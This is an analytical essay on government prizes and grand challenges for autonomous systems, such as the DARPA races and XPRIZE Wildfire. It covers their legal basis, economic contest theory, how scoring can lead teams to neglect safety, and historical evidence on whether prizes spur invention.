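# Government prizes and grand challenges for autonomous systems: what they speeded up and whether they work for safety

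## How inducement prizes work and what would count as speeding up autonomy

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal, or does best at it. The British government offered one in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude. Since 2004, governments and foundations have used such prizes to encourage work on autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that carry out a task with nobody steering them. These sponsors have offered money for vehicles that cross a desert, robots that explore tunnels, drones that put out wildfires and software that repairs other software. A grand challenge is a large public contest of this kind, built around one hard task and usually ending in a test event. Its purse is the total prize money.

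The two sponsors that matter most here are DARPA and XPRIZE. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US military and held the first big race for driverless vehicles in 2004. XPRIZE is a private foundation that runs contests with donors' money. In 1996 it announced a $10 million prize for a private crewed spacecraft. At a 2019 workshop, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School traced the recent interest in prizes to that announcement, according to the workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020).

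It is harder to say whether the contests did what their sponsors hoped. Ten years after its first race, DARPA (2014) wrote that it had aimed to accelerate the technology behind autonomous vehicles and to reach people outside the usual circle of defence researchers. The agency also admitted that the effects are hard to quantify. A team can win a prize for a machine that it, or somebody else, would have built anyway.

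### Prizes, grants, contracts and purchase commitments

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards a past achievement, with no goal announced beforehand. The 2012 *Challenge Prizes Landscape Review* from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, cites a McKinsey estimate that recognition prizes made up 97 per cent of the prize money on offer before 1991, while 78 per cent of the new money since then has gone to prizes for future solutions to problems.

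Governments can also fund inventions through grants and research contracts. With a grant, the funder pays for research as it happens and bears the loss if nothing comes of it. With a research contract, the funder picks a team and pays it for agreed work. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, uses the standard terms "push" for grants, because they subsidise the inputs to research, and "pull" for prizes, because they pay for a result. Jason Crusan, who had used both prizes and contracts at NASA, told the National Academies workshop that fixed-price contracts work best when the agency can list deliverables and dates. Prizes suit cases where it can state the problem clearly and private demand for a solution may exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* treats prizes as an alternative tool, not a substitute for grants and contracts.

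Entrants in a prize contest pay for their work up front, and most of them lose. Williams cites an argument that academics may be able to enter only if another source already supports their research. This matters for the contests below because universities supply many of the teams.

A purchase commitment goes further than a prize by tying the money to use. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries, with manufacturers earning the subsidy only on doses that buyers wanted. An American refrigerator contest of the 1990s combined the two designs. Electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient model, and Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and by Williams's account Whirlpool never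 received the prize. Contests for autonomous systems have mostly lacked such a market test. Like XPRIZE's spaceflight contest, they pay for a demonstration whether or not anyone will buy the result.

### Threshold prizes, ranked contests and who may win

A threshold prize pays only if an entrant meets a fixed standard. For example, DARPA's 2004 race offered $1 million to the first team to cover 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. No vehicle came close, so DARPA kept the money. The autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire has a similarly precise goal. Entrants must find and suppress a high-risk fire within ten minutes, somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres of difficult terrain, and leave decoy fires alone.

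The sponsor of a threshold prize has to guess in advance what is hard but possible. In 1994, the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 per cent accurate, cost less than 25 cents, and give results that a health worker with a primary education could read after two hours' training. Nobody claimed the money. Williams cites a critic who blamed the number of requirements.

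A ranked contest avoids that risk by paying the best entrants whatever standard they reach. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) describes the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where 23 teams worked through eight tasks in an hour and the top three took prizes. The drawback is that an outsider learns from the payment only that one machine did better than the rest, possibly still badly, whereas payment of a threshold prize shows that a machine did the task.

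The DARPA Triage Challenge combines the two designs. In this three-year contest, drones and ground robots search a simulated disaster scene and judge from a distance how badly each casualty is hurt. DARPA ranks the teams but also sets a minimum benchmark. Only two self-funded teams reached it in the 2025 robot competition, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

The same contest shows how much eligibility rules affect who wins the money. Some teams are funded, meaning that DARPA pays for their work under contract, and others are self-funded. In the first two years, only self-funded teams could win money, and only if they finished in the top five overall. The $300,000 first prize in 2025 therefore went to the third-place team, Coordinated Robotics, because the two highest-scoring teams were funded (DARPA, 2025). For the final in November 2026, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules*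 (2026) opened the grand prize to all teams and reserved two smaller prizes for self-funded ones. A funded team from the University of Maryland won the grand prize, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026).

This makes it harder to judge the effect of prizes alone. Both a push (funding) and a pull (the prize) contributed to the Maryland robots, and the final score does not show how much each contributed. Comparing funded with self-funded teams does not help much either, because DARPA chose which teams to fund and presumably chose ones it expected to do well.

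### The legal basis in the United States

Congress gave DARPA its own power to award prizes in October 1999. The provision is now 10 U.S.C. 4025, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. At first only DARPA's director could use it, but Congress extended it across the Defense Department in 2006, and since 2021 a prize may take the form of a procurement contract. As of November 2026, following an amendment in December 2025, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve any contest that pays out more than $2 million in cash or awards a prize worth more than $20 million. Both limits are twice the earlier ones. The statute permits prizes "to recognize outstanding achievements", which would better suit a recognition prize, but DARPA relies on it to promise money in advance.

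The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, gave every other federal agency a general power to offer prizes. Its prize section is now 15 U.S.C. 3719, *Prize competitions*. An agency may not announce a prize under it until Congress has appropriated the full purse or a private or local government source has committed the money in writing. That ought to matter to a team deciding whether to spend two years on an entry. DARPA's Triage rules, which rest on the defence provision, give teams less assurance because they make payment subject to the availability of appropriated funds.

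The 2010 Act also limits cash prizes to American citizens, permanent residents, and organisations incorporated and based mainly in the United States. The defence provision has no such clause, and a South Korean team won first prize at the Robotics Challenge. The government may not take any interest in an entrant's intellectual property under the 2010 Act without written consent. Every two years the White House science office must report to Congress on each contest, including why a prize was preferable to a contract or a grant. The report does not have to estimate what would have happened without the prize.

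### The main contests, 2004 to 2026

The table covers contests for vehicles and robots. For the Subterranean Challenge, on exploring underground spaces, it gives the prize pool that VentureBeat's *Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State team wins first leg* reported in 2019. The contest in the last row, from DARPA's *Surgical*, is still under way. XPRIZE (2026) announced the Wildfire awards on 23 September 2026.

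| Contest | Date | Task | Purse | Goal met? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2004 | Drive 142 miles of desert in under 10 hours | $1 million | No; best vehicle went 7.5 miles | DARPA |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2005 | Drive 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Yes; five vehicles finished | DARPA |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | Drive in a staged city among traffic, obeying the rules | $2 million first prize | Yes; six of 11 finished | DARPA |
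| DARPA Robotics Challenge | 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks in an hour | $3.5 million | Ranked; South Korean team first | *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* |
| DARPA Subterranean Challenge | 2019–2021 | Explore tunnels, underground facilities and caves | $4.5 million | Ranked | VentureBeat |
| DARPA Triage Challenge (robots) | 2024–2026 | Find casualties and assess injuries from a distance | $1.5 million to the 2026 winner | Ranked, with a minimum benchmark | Violante |
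| XPRIZE Wildfire, autonomous track | 2023–2026 | Find and suppress a fire in 10 minutes across 1,000 sq km | $5 million of $11 million | Awardees named September 2026 | XPRIZE |
| DARPA Surgical Competition | Opened by 2026 | Assist with, then perform, trauma surgery | $3.5 million | Under way | DARPA |

DARPA has also used the format for software. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, programs called cyber reasoning systems had to find flaws in other programs, write repairs and install them on a network in real time, with no human help.

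Only the early vehicle races gave a plain yes-or-no result. No vehicle finished in March 2004, and five did in 2005. Several things could explain the improvement. DARPA doubled the prize, sensors and computers improved for everyone during the eighteen months between the races, and the teams had a failed attempt to learn from.

### Three accounts of what a contest does

According to the acceleration account, the ability arrived sooner because the prize money and deadline led teams to work harder on the set task or start on it earlier. If this is right, progress on the task should speed up after the announcement and outpace progress on similar tasks without a prize. A contest system should also manage things that a baseline, meaning an ordinary existing method on the same course, cannot.

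On the recruitment account, the contest changed who worked in the field. Many entrants should then have come from other work, and they should stay on afterwards, in laboratories or in companies they start. The effect may take years to appear, and it may appear in tasks the contest never set. Even a contest that nobody wins can succeed in this way. Scott Wadle, DARPA's liaison to the Marine Corps, credited the failed 2004 race with creating a community of students, off-road racers and "backyard mechanics" whose fresh thinking led to the later advances. This account and the acceleration account can both be true, since new people may eventually speed the field up. But recruitment would act less directly and more slowly, and the evidence for it would be in entrants' careers rather than their contest scores.

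On the display account, the contest only gathered work that was already under way and put it in front of an audience. If so, the leading teams should be groups with earlier funding and working prototypes, their methods should mostly predate the announcement, and progress should continue on its earlier trend. Only attention from the press, investors and buyers should jump. That attention can still be worth paying for, since a buyer who has watched a machine work may order one sooner.

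American law allows for prizes that roughly match all three accounts. The 2010 Act lists prizes for solving a well-defined problem, "exposition" prizes that promote ideas which might not otherwise attract attention, and "participation" prizes that lead contestants to learn new skills. A contest that only displayed existing work may have succeeded if its sponsor wanted an exhibition, but not if the sponsor wanted a new ability. DARPA tends to have several goals at once. Its Triage rules list new ways of detecting injury as the main goal and a collaborative community as another.

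The evidence that sponsors quote most often does little to show which account is right. DARPA counted 195 teams in the 2005 race, but the count would be the same whether they were newcomers or established groups with a new reason to put their name on a vehicle.

### Additionality and the missing date

Economists call the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the contest its additionality. The outcome might be a number of people, or the quality of a machine. Where it is a date, additionality takes the form of acceleration, which one can write as

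$$A = T_0 - T_1$$

where $T_1$ is the date at which the ability arrived with the contest and $T_0$ is the date at which it would have arrived without it. For driving across a desert, $T_1$ is 2005. If vehicles would otherwise have managed it in 2009, then $A$ is four years. If some laboratory would have got there in 2005 regardless, $A$ is zero and the display account is right, at least about the machines. $A$ could even be negative. Williams reports a worry that researchers who hope to win a prize stop sharing their results, and enough secrecy could slow a field by more than the money speeds it up.

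Both dates have to refer to the same thing. Without DARPA, nobody would have sent driverless vehicles around that particular course in Nevada, so $T_0$ has to mean the date at which a vehicle could have done it. Both dates must also refer either to the first demonstration or to regular use. Whirlpool's efficient refrigerator existed in 1993, but customers still did not want it at the price. A contest might bring a demonstration forward by years without speeding up the transition into products and purchases.

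The larger problem is that nobody observes $T_0$. Williams gives the example of an XPRIZE offer of $10 million for faster sequencing of human genomes. Once the prize is offered, nobody can observe how sequencing would have progressed without it. Comparing the years before and after the announcement does not solve this, because other things change too. Several firms, for example, were already investing in better sequencing. Sponsors may also pick goals that already look promising to everybody else, in which case prizes would tend to be announced shortly before advances that were coming anyway. Nesta's managers rightly ask beforehand whether a prize will accelerate progress "rather than just reward past success". All but a handful of the about 200 inducement prizes on a list that McKinsey compiled had found a winner, but this does not answer that question, because one would expect most prizes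 to be won in either case.

One way to deal with the remaining unknown, $T_0$, is to try a range of values and see whether the verdict changes. Ernst Berndt and colleagues did this for a proposed purchase commitment for a malaria vaccine, again by Williams's account. If the commitment brought both the vaccine and its use in poor countries forward by ten years, it would cost about $23 for each year of healthy life it saved. If it advanced development by one year and adoption by two, the cost would still be under $100, a common threshold for good value in the poorest countries. The case for the commitment therefore didn't require a precise $T_0$, but it did require putting a value on each year gained, which is much harder to do for a robot that climbs stairs.

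The other approach is to compare the technology with one that was moving at a similar pace before the announcement and had no prize. For a driverless vehicle race, this might be a neighbouring branch of robotics. Williams points out that money for one vaccine may come out of the budget for another, so the second vaccine is no longer an unaffected comparison. Robotics contests may cause the same problem by drawing engineers away from other work. If a race drew its engineers from the neighbouring branch, the race slowed that branch down, and the gap between the two would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

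## What economic theory predicts about prizes, effort and speed

Economists have a simple model of how much contestants spend to win a prize. It grew out of Gordon Tullock's work, from 1967 onwards, on firms that lobby governments for favours. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón also applies it to research prizes, where the spending can produce something useful. The model predicts how much contestants spend but not how soon they succeed, so predicting the acceleration that sponsors hope for takes a further step.

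### How much the teams spend

Suppose that $n$ equally able teams compete for a single prize $V$, and that each team's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If a team spends $x_i$ and all the teams together spend $S$, the team can expect to gain

$$\frac{x_i}{S}V - x_i$$

It pays to spend more as long as an extra dollar raises the team's expected winnings by more than a dollar. The team therefore stops where $V(S-x_i)/S^2 = 1$. Equal teams all stop at the same amount $x$, so $S = nx$, and solving for $x$ gives

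$$x = \frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}$$

Together the teams spend $V(n-1)/n$. Here are the results for a prize of $2 million, which is what DARPA offered in 2005.

| Teams | Spending per team | Total spending | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $180,000 | $1,800,000 | $20,000 |
| 40 | $48,750 | $1,950,000 | $1,250 |

With more rivals, each team spends less. The total rises towards $2 million but never passes it.

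This limit doesn't depend on the exact formula. Corchón gives a version in which a team's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to some power. With a power of one half, luck matters more, and every spending figure in the table halves. With a high power, the team that spends slightly more almost always wins, and some early writers thought that teams might then spend more in total than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, solved that case and found no equilibrium in which they do. (In an equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own spending plan.) A team can always stay out of the contest and lose nothing, so no team enters expecting a loss. Since the teams' expected gains add up to the prize minus their total expected spending, that spending can't exceed the prize.

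The limit on teams' combined spending is even lower for a threshold prize, because the sponsor keeps the money if no team meets the threshold. If the teams in DARPA's 2004 race had thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would finish, they should have spent at most $500,000 in total on the $1 million prize.

Some real contestants have spent far more than the model allows. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a review by Challenge Works, which runs prizes itself, reports that teams invested over $100 million in pursuit of XPRIZE's $10 million spaceflight prize, and gives a similar ratio for a contest to build lunar landers. If the spaceflight teams calculated correctly, they must have expected other rewards worth at least $90 million, such as reputation, later contracts or investment. Teams seeking later contracts might have spent much of the money without a contest, so the ratios that sponsors like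 to quote may overstate how much spending the prizes caused.

The other possibility is that the teams miscalculated. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort by some factor. If each of ten teams thinks its dollars count double, the reasoning above leads each to spend about $298,000 on a $2 million prize, or nearly $3 million in total. A tenfold excess is hard to explain this way, though. With the simple formula, overconfidence can raise total spending to at most $n/4$ times the prize, so a tenfold excess would take at least 40 teams, and with exactly 40, each would have to think its dollars counted 39 times as much as they do. Overconfidence beyond that level reduces spending, because each team thinks it is already likely to win.

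*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* lists several laboratory experiments in which subjects overspent, even though they had no contracts to win or investors to attract. So error probably explains some of the excess in real contests, but hardly most of it.

### Who enters

Corchón also lets the number of teams vary. Each team could instead do other work for a net return of $\rho$, so teams keep entering until the contest is no more attractive than that work. In the simple case above, this gives $n = \sqrt{V/\rho}$. If the other work would earn a team $20,000 net, a $2 million prize attracts ten teams, and each spends $180,000. An $8 million prize attracts twenty teams, and each spends $380,000. Quadrupling the prize roughly doubles both the number of teams and the effort of each.

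Teams differ in ability, however, and weaker ones may stay away. Take three strong teams with equal costs and a fourth that has to spend more to achieve the same effect. By Corchón's condition for entry, the fourth takes part only if its costs are less than 50 per cent above those of the others. With ten strong rivals the margin shrinks to about 11 per cent. This is awkward for the recruitment account, because newcomers to a field usually start with higher costs. If cash were all that mattered, a contest full of established laboratories would put off the outsiders whom the sponsor hoped to attract. (Those who do enter may also perform worse: Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found that most entrants in software contests responded badly to extra rivals, while the most skilled responded well.)

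### Parallel attempts and duplicated work

A contest can also speed up a field by getting many teams to try at once. If each of $n$ teams has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 15$, this comes to about 54 per cent.

If 5 per cent is each team's chance of success in any one year, the formula also gives the expected time to the first success. One team working alone would need twenty years on average, and fifteen would need just under two. How much time a contest with fifteen teams saves depends on how many of them would have been at work anyway. If one would have, the contest saves about eighteen years. If ten would have, they would have needed about two and a half years on average, so the contest saves less than eight months.

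Not every contest produces a date that can be compared with when the technology would otherwise have arrived. Keller, following the economist Curtis Taylor, distinguishes research tournaments, in which the sponsor fixes the date and lets the quality vary, from innovation races, in which it fixes the standard and lets the date vary. DARPA's desert races fixed both, so the agency had to hold a second race when nobody met the standard in the first. To judge the effect of a ranked contest, one would have to compare how good the best machine was on the day with how good it would have been without the contest.

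The 54 per cent figure also depends on the teams failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that this year's sensors are too poor for any team to succeed, and that each team has a 10 per cent chance if the sensors are good enough. Each team's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one success drops to 40 per cent. Sponsors should therefore want teams to try different methods. Letina and Schmutzler show in *Inducing Variety* that a suitable contest can encourage this when nobody knows the best approach in advance. In the contest design that is best for the buyer, suppliers must choose between two prices, one low and one high.

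Extra attempts also cost money. Say that success is worth $40 million to the public and each attempt costs $1 million. The first team adds five percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $2 million. The fourteenth adds about 2.6 points, worth just over $1 million, and the fifteenth adds less than it costs. Suppose the sponsor offers the full $40 million as a prize, and every team has the same chance of winning it. Then 32 teams will enter, because each considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much its entry lowers the others' chances. Together they spend $32 million on an 81 per cent chance of something worth $40 million, so their costs use up nearly all of the expected benefit. A prize of about $27.5 million would have attracted fourteen teams, the best number for the public.

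Challenge Works describes this as a common pool problem, in which racing teams duplicate each other's work. My example overstates the problem in one respect, because it counts the losers' work as worthless. Engineers who learned their skills on a losing vehicle can use them elsewhere, and if prizes work by recruiting people into a field, that is a large part of their purpose.

Some theorists recommend much smaller contests. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) models firms that pay for one research attempt at a time, keep their best result and stop once it is good enough. Each firm makes less effort as more firms enter, so the sponsor does better to limit entry, and can charge an entry fee. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) let firms differ in ability and find that, under certain conditions, the sponsor buys a given amount of research most cheaply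 with only two contestants. The sponsor can pick the best two by auctioning the places and making every bidder pay, including those that don't get in.

Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, tested Taylor's model on 103 students, who paid for random numbers, hoping to draw the highest in their group. On average the students behaved much as the model predicted, but they sometimes overspent in long contests with many rivals. The paper warns defence buyers that such contests could bankrupt some suppliers.

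If everyone knows roughly how to build the machine and success depends on effort, a sponsor should want a few strong teams that each work hard. It should want many teams when nobody knows which method will succeed, even though each team will then put in less effort. The desert races, at least in 2004, look more like the case where the right method is unknown.

### Prizes compared with patents, grants and contracts

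The best way to pay for an invention depends partly on how much the funder and the researchers each know about the costs and benefits of the research. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts on this basis. As Williams explains the argument, a patent lets its owner charge a high price, so some people go without a product even though they would pay more than it costs to make. If the government knows as much as the researchers about the costs and benefits, it can avoid this loss with a prize or a contract. If the researchers know more, a patent may be better, because firms have their own reasons to drop bad projects and the government needn't decide which ones are worthwhile.

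According to Challenge Works, Wright also found that prizes work best on moderately difficult problems when research capacity is scarce, presumably because a large reward cannot then attract many teams that duplicate each other's work. For routine work with a high chance of success, a grant or contract is enough. The choice between prizes and patents is less stark for autonomous systems than in Wright's model, since winners can usually keep their patents as well as the prize money.

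A contract also needs something that a court can check. Taylor considers a sponsor who cannot observe how hard the researchers work and cannot prove to a court how good the result is. Such a sponsor could promise $2 million for a sufficiently good robot, then keep the money by declaring the robot not good enough. Researchers who foresee this won't make the effort. In a ranked contest, the sponsor has to pay somebody, so it gains nothing by understating the quality of the best entry. Ranked contests can therefore work for qualities that are hard to write into a rule, while a threshold prize needs a standard that both sides can check, such as a finishing line.

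The model of equal teams also ignores the need to finance an entry in advance. With ten teams and a $2 million prize, each spends $180,000 for an average profit of $20,000, but nine of the ten lose everything they spend. A company with many projects can absorb that loss more easily than a small laboratory can, and Taylor's entry fee would increase the amount at risk. Grants remove the problem for the teams that get them, but the funder can't easily see whether those teams are working hard. DARPA's mixture of funded and self-funded teams is one compromise.

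| Instrument | What the funder has to know in advance | Who bears the cost of failure | What somebody has to check | Can a poor team take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Little; buyers decide what the invention is worth | Inventor and investors | That the invention is new | Only with investors |
| Grant | Which researchers are promising | Funder | That the money went on research | Yes, if the funder picks it |
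| Research contract | The task, a fair price and a capable supplier | Funder or supplier, depending on the terms | Delivery of the agreed work | Yes, if the funder picks it |
| Threshold prize | A goal that is hard but possible, and its value | Entrants | Whether an entry met the standard | Only with other support |
| Ranked contest | Which qualities to score | Losing entrants | Which entry is best | Only with other support |

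A sponsor that intends to buy the winning machine can also offer the production contract as the prize. In 1991, for example, Lockheed won a US Air Force fly-off between fighter designs and with it a production contract worth an estimated $90 billion or more. A possible drawback is that the best inventor may not be the cheapest manufacturer. The sponsor could instead pay the inventor in cash and have the cheapest firm build the machine.

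Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, show that this is right only if the buyer can see what production would cost each firm. Usually only the firms know, so whichever firm gets the order makes some profit on it. The buyer can use that profit to reward the inventor by slightly favouring it for the order. Suppose the inventor gets the order at up to $1,000 above the best rival. This matters only when the two are within $1,000 of each other, and then the buyer loses at most $1,000. A larger preference raises both the chance of a loss and its size, so for small preferences the buyer's loss grows with the square of the preference. The inventor's reward grows in proportion to the preference, so a slight preference costs the buyer very little compared with the reward it creates.

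Che and colleagues conclude that the follow-on contract should be the main reward, with cash added only for especially valuable inventions. The buyer should favour inventors with good proposals, handicap those with poor ones, and never split a cash prize. They cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge as an example of paying in cash. Their result is only a limited criticism of DARPA, because it assumes a buyer ready to order the product, and in 2015 nobody was about to order disaster robots in large numbers.

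### When the score leaves out safety

The contests discussed so far reward the one thing the sponsor wants. In practice, a sponsor usually wants several qualities and can score only some of them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of this problem for employees who divide their effort among several tasks. If the employer can measure only some of the tasks, stronger bonuses for those draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage can then be the best choice, even if the employer has good measures of output on the measured tasks and the employees respond strongly to bonuses.

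The same thing can happen to a team building a driverless vehicle. Suppose the team has 100 engineer-weeks to divide between speed and safety, and each quality earns points equal to ten times the square root of the weeks spent on it, so the first weeks add the most points. The sponsor values both qualities equally, and without a contest the team does too, perhaps because its future customers will. The contest scores only speed, so the team now gives speed more weight.

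| Importance of speed relative to safety, for the team | Weeks on speed | Weeks on safety | Speed points | Safety points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (no contest) | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| Twice as important | 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| Three times as important | 90 | 10 | 95 | 32 | 126 |
| Only speed matters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

(Totals come from unrounded figures.) In the third row, the vehicle is a third faster than without the contest, but its safety has fallen by more than half. Anyone who saw only the race would call the contest a success. The prize might also get the team to work longer than 100 weeks, but with nine weeks in ten going to speed, the team would have to work 500 weeks to bring safety back to its level without the contest.

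Scoring safety as well, with equal weight, is the obvious remedy, but safety is hard to measure. A judge can time a vehicle in one run, but needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A contest final has only a handful of runs. If safety is scored on so few, teams will prepare for the hazards they expect on the course and put less effort into the parts of safety that aren't scored. Deducting points for mistakes, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did for inaccurate submissions, is easier, although it can make teams hold back attempts that might have worked.

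A sponsor can also set a minimum safety score and disqualify any vehicle below it. In the example, reaching a minimum of 60 safety points takes 36 weeks. The remaining 64 weeks produce 80 speed points, for a total of 140, close to the best possible. The sponsor still has to measure safety, but only well enough to tell whether a vehicle meets the minimum. It also has to choose the right minimum. If it requires 90 points, the team has only 19 weeks left for speed and the total drops to 134. Teams also have no reason to exceed the minimum.

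The sponsor could also make the prize smaller and pay for more of the work through grants, much as an employer might pay a fixed wage. This gives teams less reason to neglect safety, but also less reason to work fast, and speed was the reason for holding a contest. Or the sponsor could pay a separate group to look for dangerous faults. That adds expense, and the builders still need a reason to fix what the testers find.

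Finally, the sponsor can let winners keep their patents and sell what they have built. Alberto Galasso and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper, summarised by Challenge Works, that large prizes and patents go well together because the cash rewards the qualities that the rules can specify and later sales reward the others, such as ease of use. Sales reward safety only as far as buyers can recognise a safer machine and will pay more for it. Buyers have little reason to pay more to protect pedestrians whom the vehicle might hit.

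## Statistical studies and experiments on whether prizes produce more invention

Researchers need a comparison group to measure how much extra invention a prize produces, and large modern contests rarely provide one. The most complete statistics on inducement prizes are therefore about Victorian farm machinery, and the best experiments used software contests that lasted a few days.

### Prizes for farm machinery

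The Royal Agricultural Society of England held its first show in 1839 and offered prizes there for better machines. It soon began publishing its list of cash prizes and medals a year before each show. Judges tested the entries in the field and could withhold a prize. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. The Society kept the contest open, and an improved machine from the American maker Cyrus McCormick won the medal a year later.

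Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected the records of 98 shows up to 1939, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, and matched them with British patents. From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes on a plan fixed in 1855: tillage and drainage one year, cultivating and harvesting the next, and the preparation of crops and cattle feed in the third. The prizes could therefore hardly have followed rises and falls in invention. This matters because if the Society had offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, more patents in those fields would not show that the prizes caused them.

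Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into twelve categories and estimated an equation of this form:

$$E[P_{jt}] = \exp(\gamma_1 \ln M_{j,t-1} + \gamma_2 D_{j,t-1} + c_j + \tau_t + \text{trend}_j)$$

Here $P_{jt}$ is the number of patents in category $j$ in year $t$, $M$ is the prize money announced the year before, and $D$ is the number of medals. The term $c_j$ allows for categories that always have many patents, $\tau_t$ allows for anything that affects all categories in one year, such as a cut in patent fees, and the last term allows for gradual growth or decline. After these adjustments, the equation in effect compares the number of plough patents in a year with a medal for ploughs to the number in other years. If $\gamma_2$ is 0.08, one more medal goes with about 8 per cent more patents.

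They found roughly this for the rotation years. A gold medal was associated with 12 to 16 per cent more patents, while doubling the prize money added less than 1 per cent. The medal effects were larger among patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, presumably the more valuable ones, at 18 per cent for any medal and 23 per cent for a gold one. Over the whole century, a gold medal was associated with an even larger increase in the number of entries, of 53 per cent.

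The patent results come from at most sixteen shows. Prizes made no detectable difference to the number of patents over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880. Busy fields can't explain this, because they would make prizes look more effective outside the rotation years. Brunt and colleagues suggest that rotation helped by giving inventors more time to prepare. That may be right, but the case for prizes would be stronger if the effect had also appeared over the longer periods.

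The timing of patents can also distort the results. Suppose a maker finishes a new plough two years before the next prize for ploughs, and waits until then to patent it. The figures will show an extra patent in a prize year, although the prize has only delayed the plough by two years. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may have done this. They also point out that their figures omit unpatented inventions, so the true effect could be larger. Only about a fifth of the entries had patents, a share similar to that among mechanical exhibits at the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851.

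Prizes may also have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another without increasing invention overall. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas checked this by following people who entered more than once. Of 454 repeat entrants in the rotation years, 95 changed category, and entrants were no more likely to change when the new category offered a prize. Gold medals were also associated with more patents among agricultural inventors who never entered a contest, perhaps because they learned from the prize list which machines farmers wanted. In their 2011 draft, the researchers concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. In the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they concluded that it explains part of the increase. Challenge Works summarises the published article but still gives the draft's stronger conclusion.

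### Medals, money and publicity

Medals seem to have worked mainly as advertising. Half of the shows with attendance records drew about 100,000 visitors or more, many of them possible buyers, and a winning maker could advertise the Society's approval. The average money prize was only about a third of the price of one machine, and in 1848 the makers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. But the Society often offered medals and money for the same machines, and several of the medal effects become uncertain after controlling for the money. The evidence that medals worked better than cash is therefore weaker than the evidence that prizes affected entry.

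Rethink Priorities, a think tank that reviewed evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy on whether prizes work, found mixed results in other studies. In some, including a ten-day software contest with over 500 developers, cash produced more innovation than non-cash rewards alone. The think tank still concluded that prestige usually matters more than cash, and it advised against very large purses.

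The strongest statistics on publicity concern recognition prizes. In the study that Rethink Priorities found most convincing, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined 405 scientific prizes given between 1970 and 2007. They matched each prizewinning research topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. Within five to ten years of the award, the prizewinning topics had 40 per cent more publications and had attracted 37 per cent more newcomers than the matched topics. However, prize committees may spot promising topics before their growth shows up in the figures, in which case some of the later growth would have happened without the award.

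Tom Nicholas, who co-wrote the farm machinery study, also studied prize competitions in Japan between 1885 and 1911, which rewarded finished inventions. Prefectures that held a competition had 11 to 15 per cent more patents three years later, though the estimates are imprecise. Nicholas also compared costs with benefits, which is rare in this literature. The competitions cost more per extra patent than a patent was worth, but they look better if one also counts unpatented inventions and the ideas that spread to neighbouring prefectures.

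### The longitude prize and the case against prizes

Before these studies, the case for prizes rested largely on stories, above all that of the British longitude prize of 1714, which was worth up to £20,000. The clockmaker John Harrison found a way to measure longitude at sea in the 1750s, after decades of experiments. Writers disagree on whether anyone won the prize. Santos and Korzekwa (2022) list it as awarded to Harrison, while others say it was never paid. According to Brunt and colleagues, Harrison received part of the money in 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

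The dispute is a good example of the problem in Taylor's model, where a sponsor can avoid paying by finding fault with the invention. The story is weak evidence that prizes speed up invention, because about forty years passed between the offer and Harrison's solution, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the offer.

Another popular story is about Louis Daguerre's method of photography. As Williams recounts the usual version, the French government bought Daguerre's patent in 1839, gave the method to the public and set off a wave of improvements. But the economic historian Zorina Khan argues in *Inventing Prizes* (2015) that Daguerre never had a French patent and got the money by lobbying.

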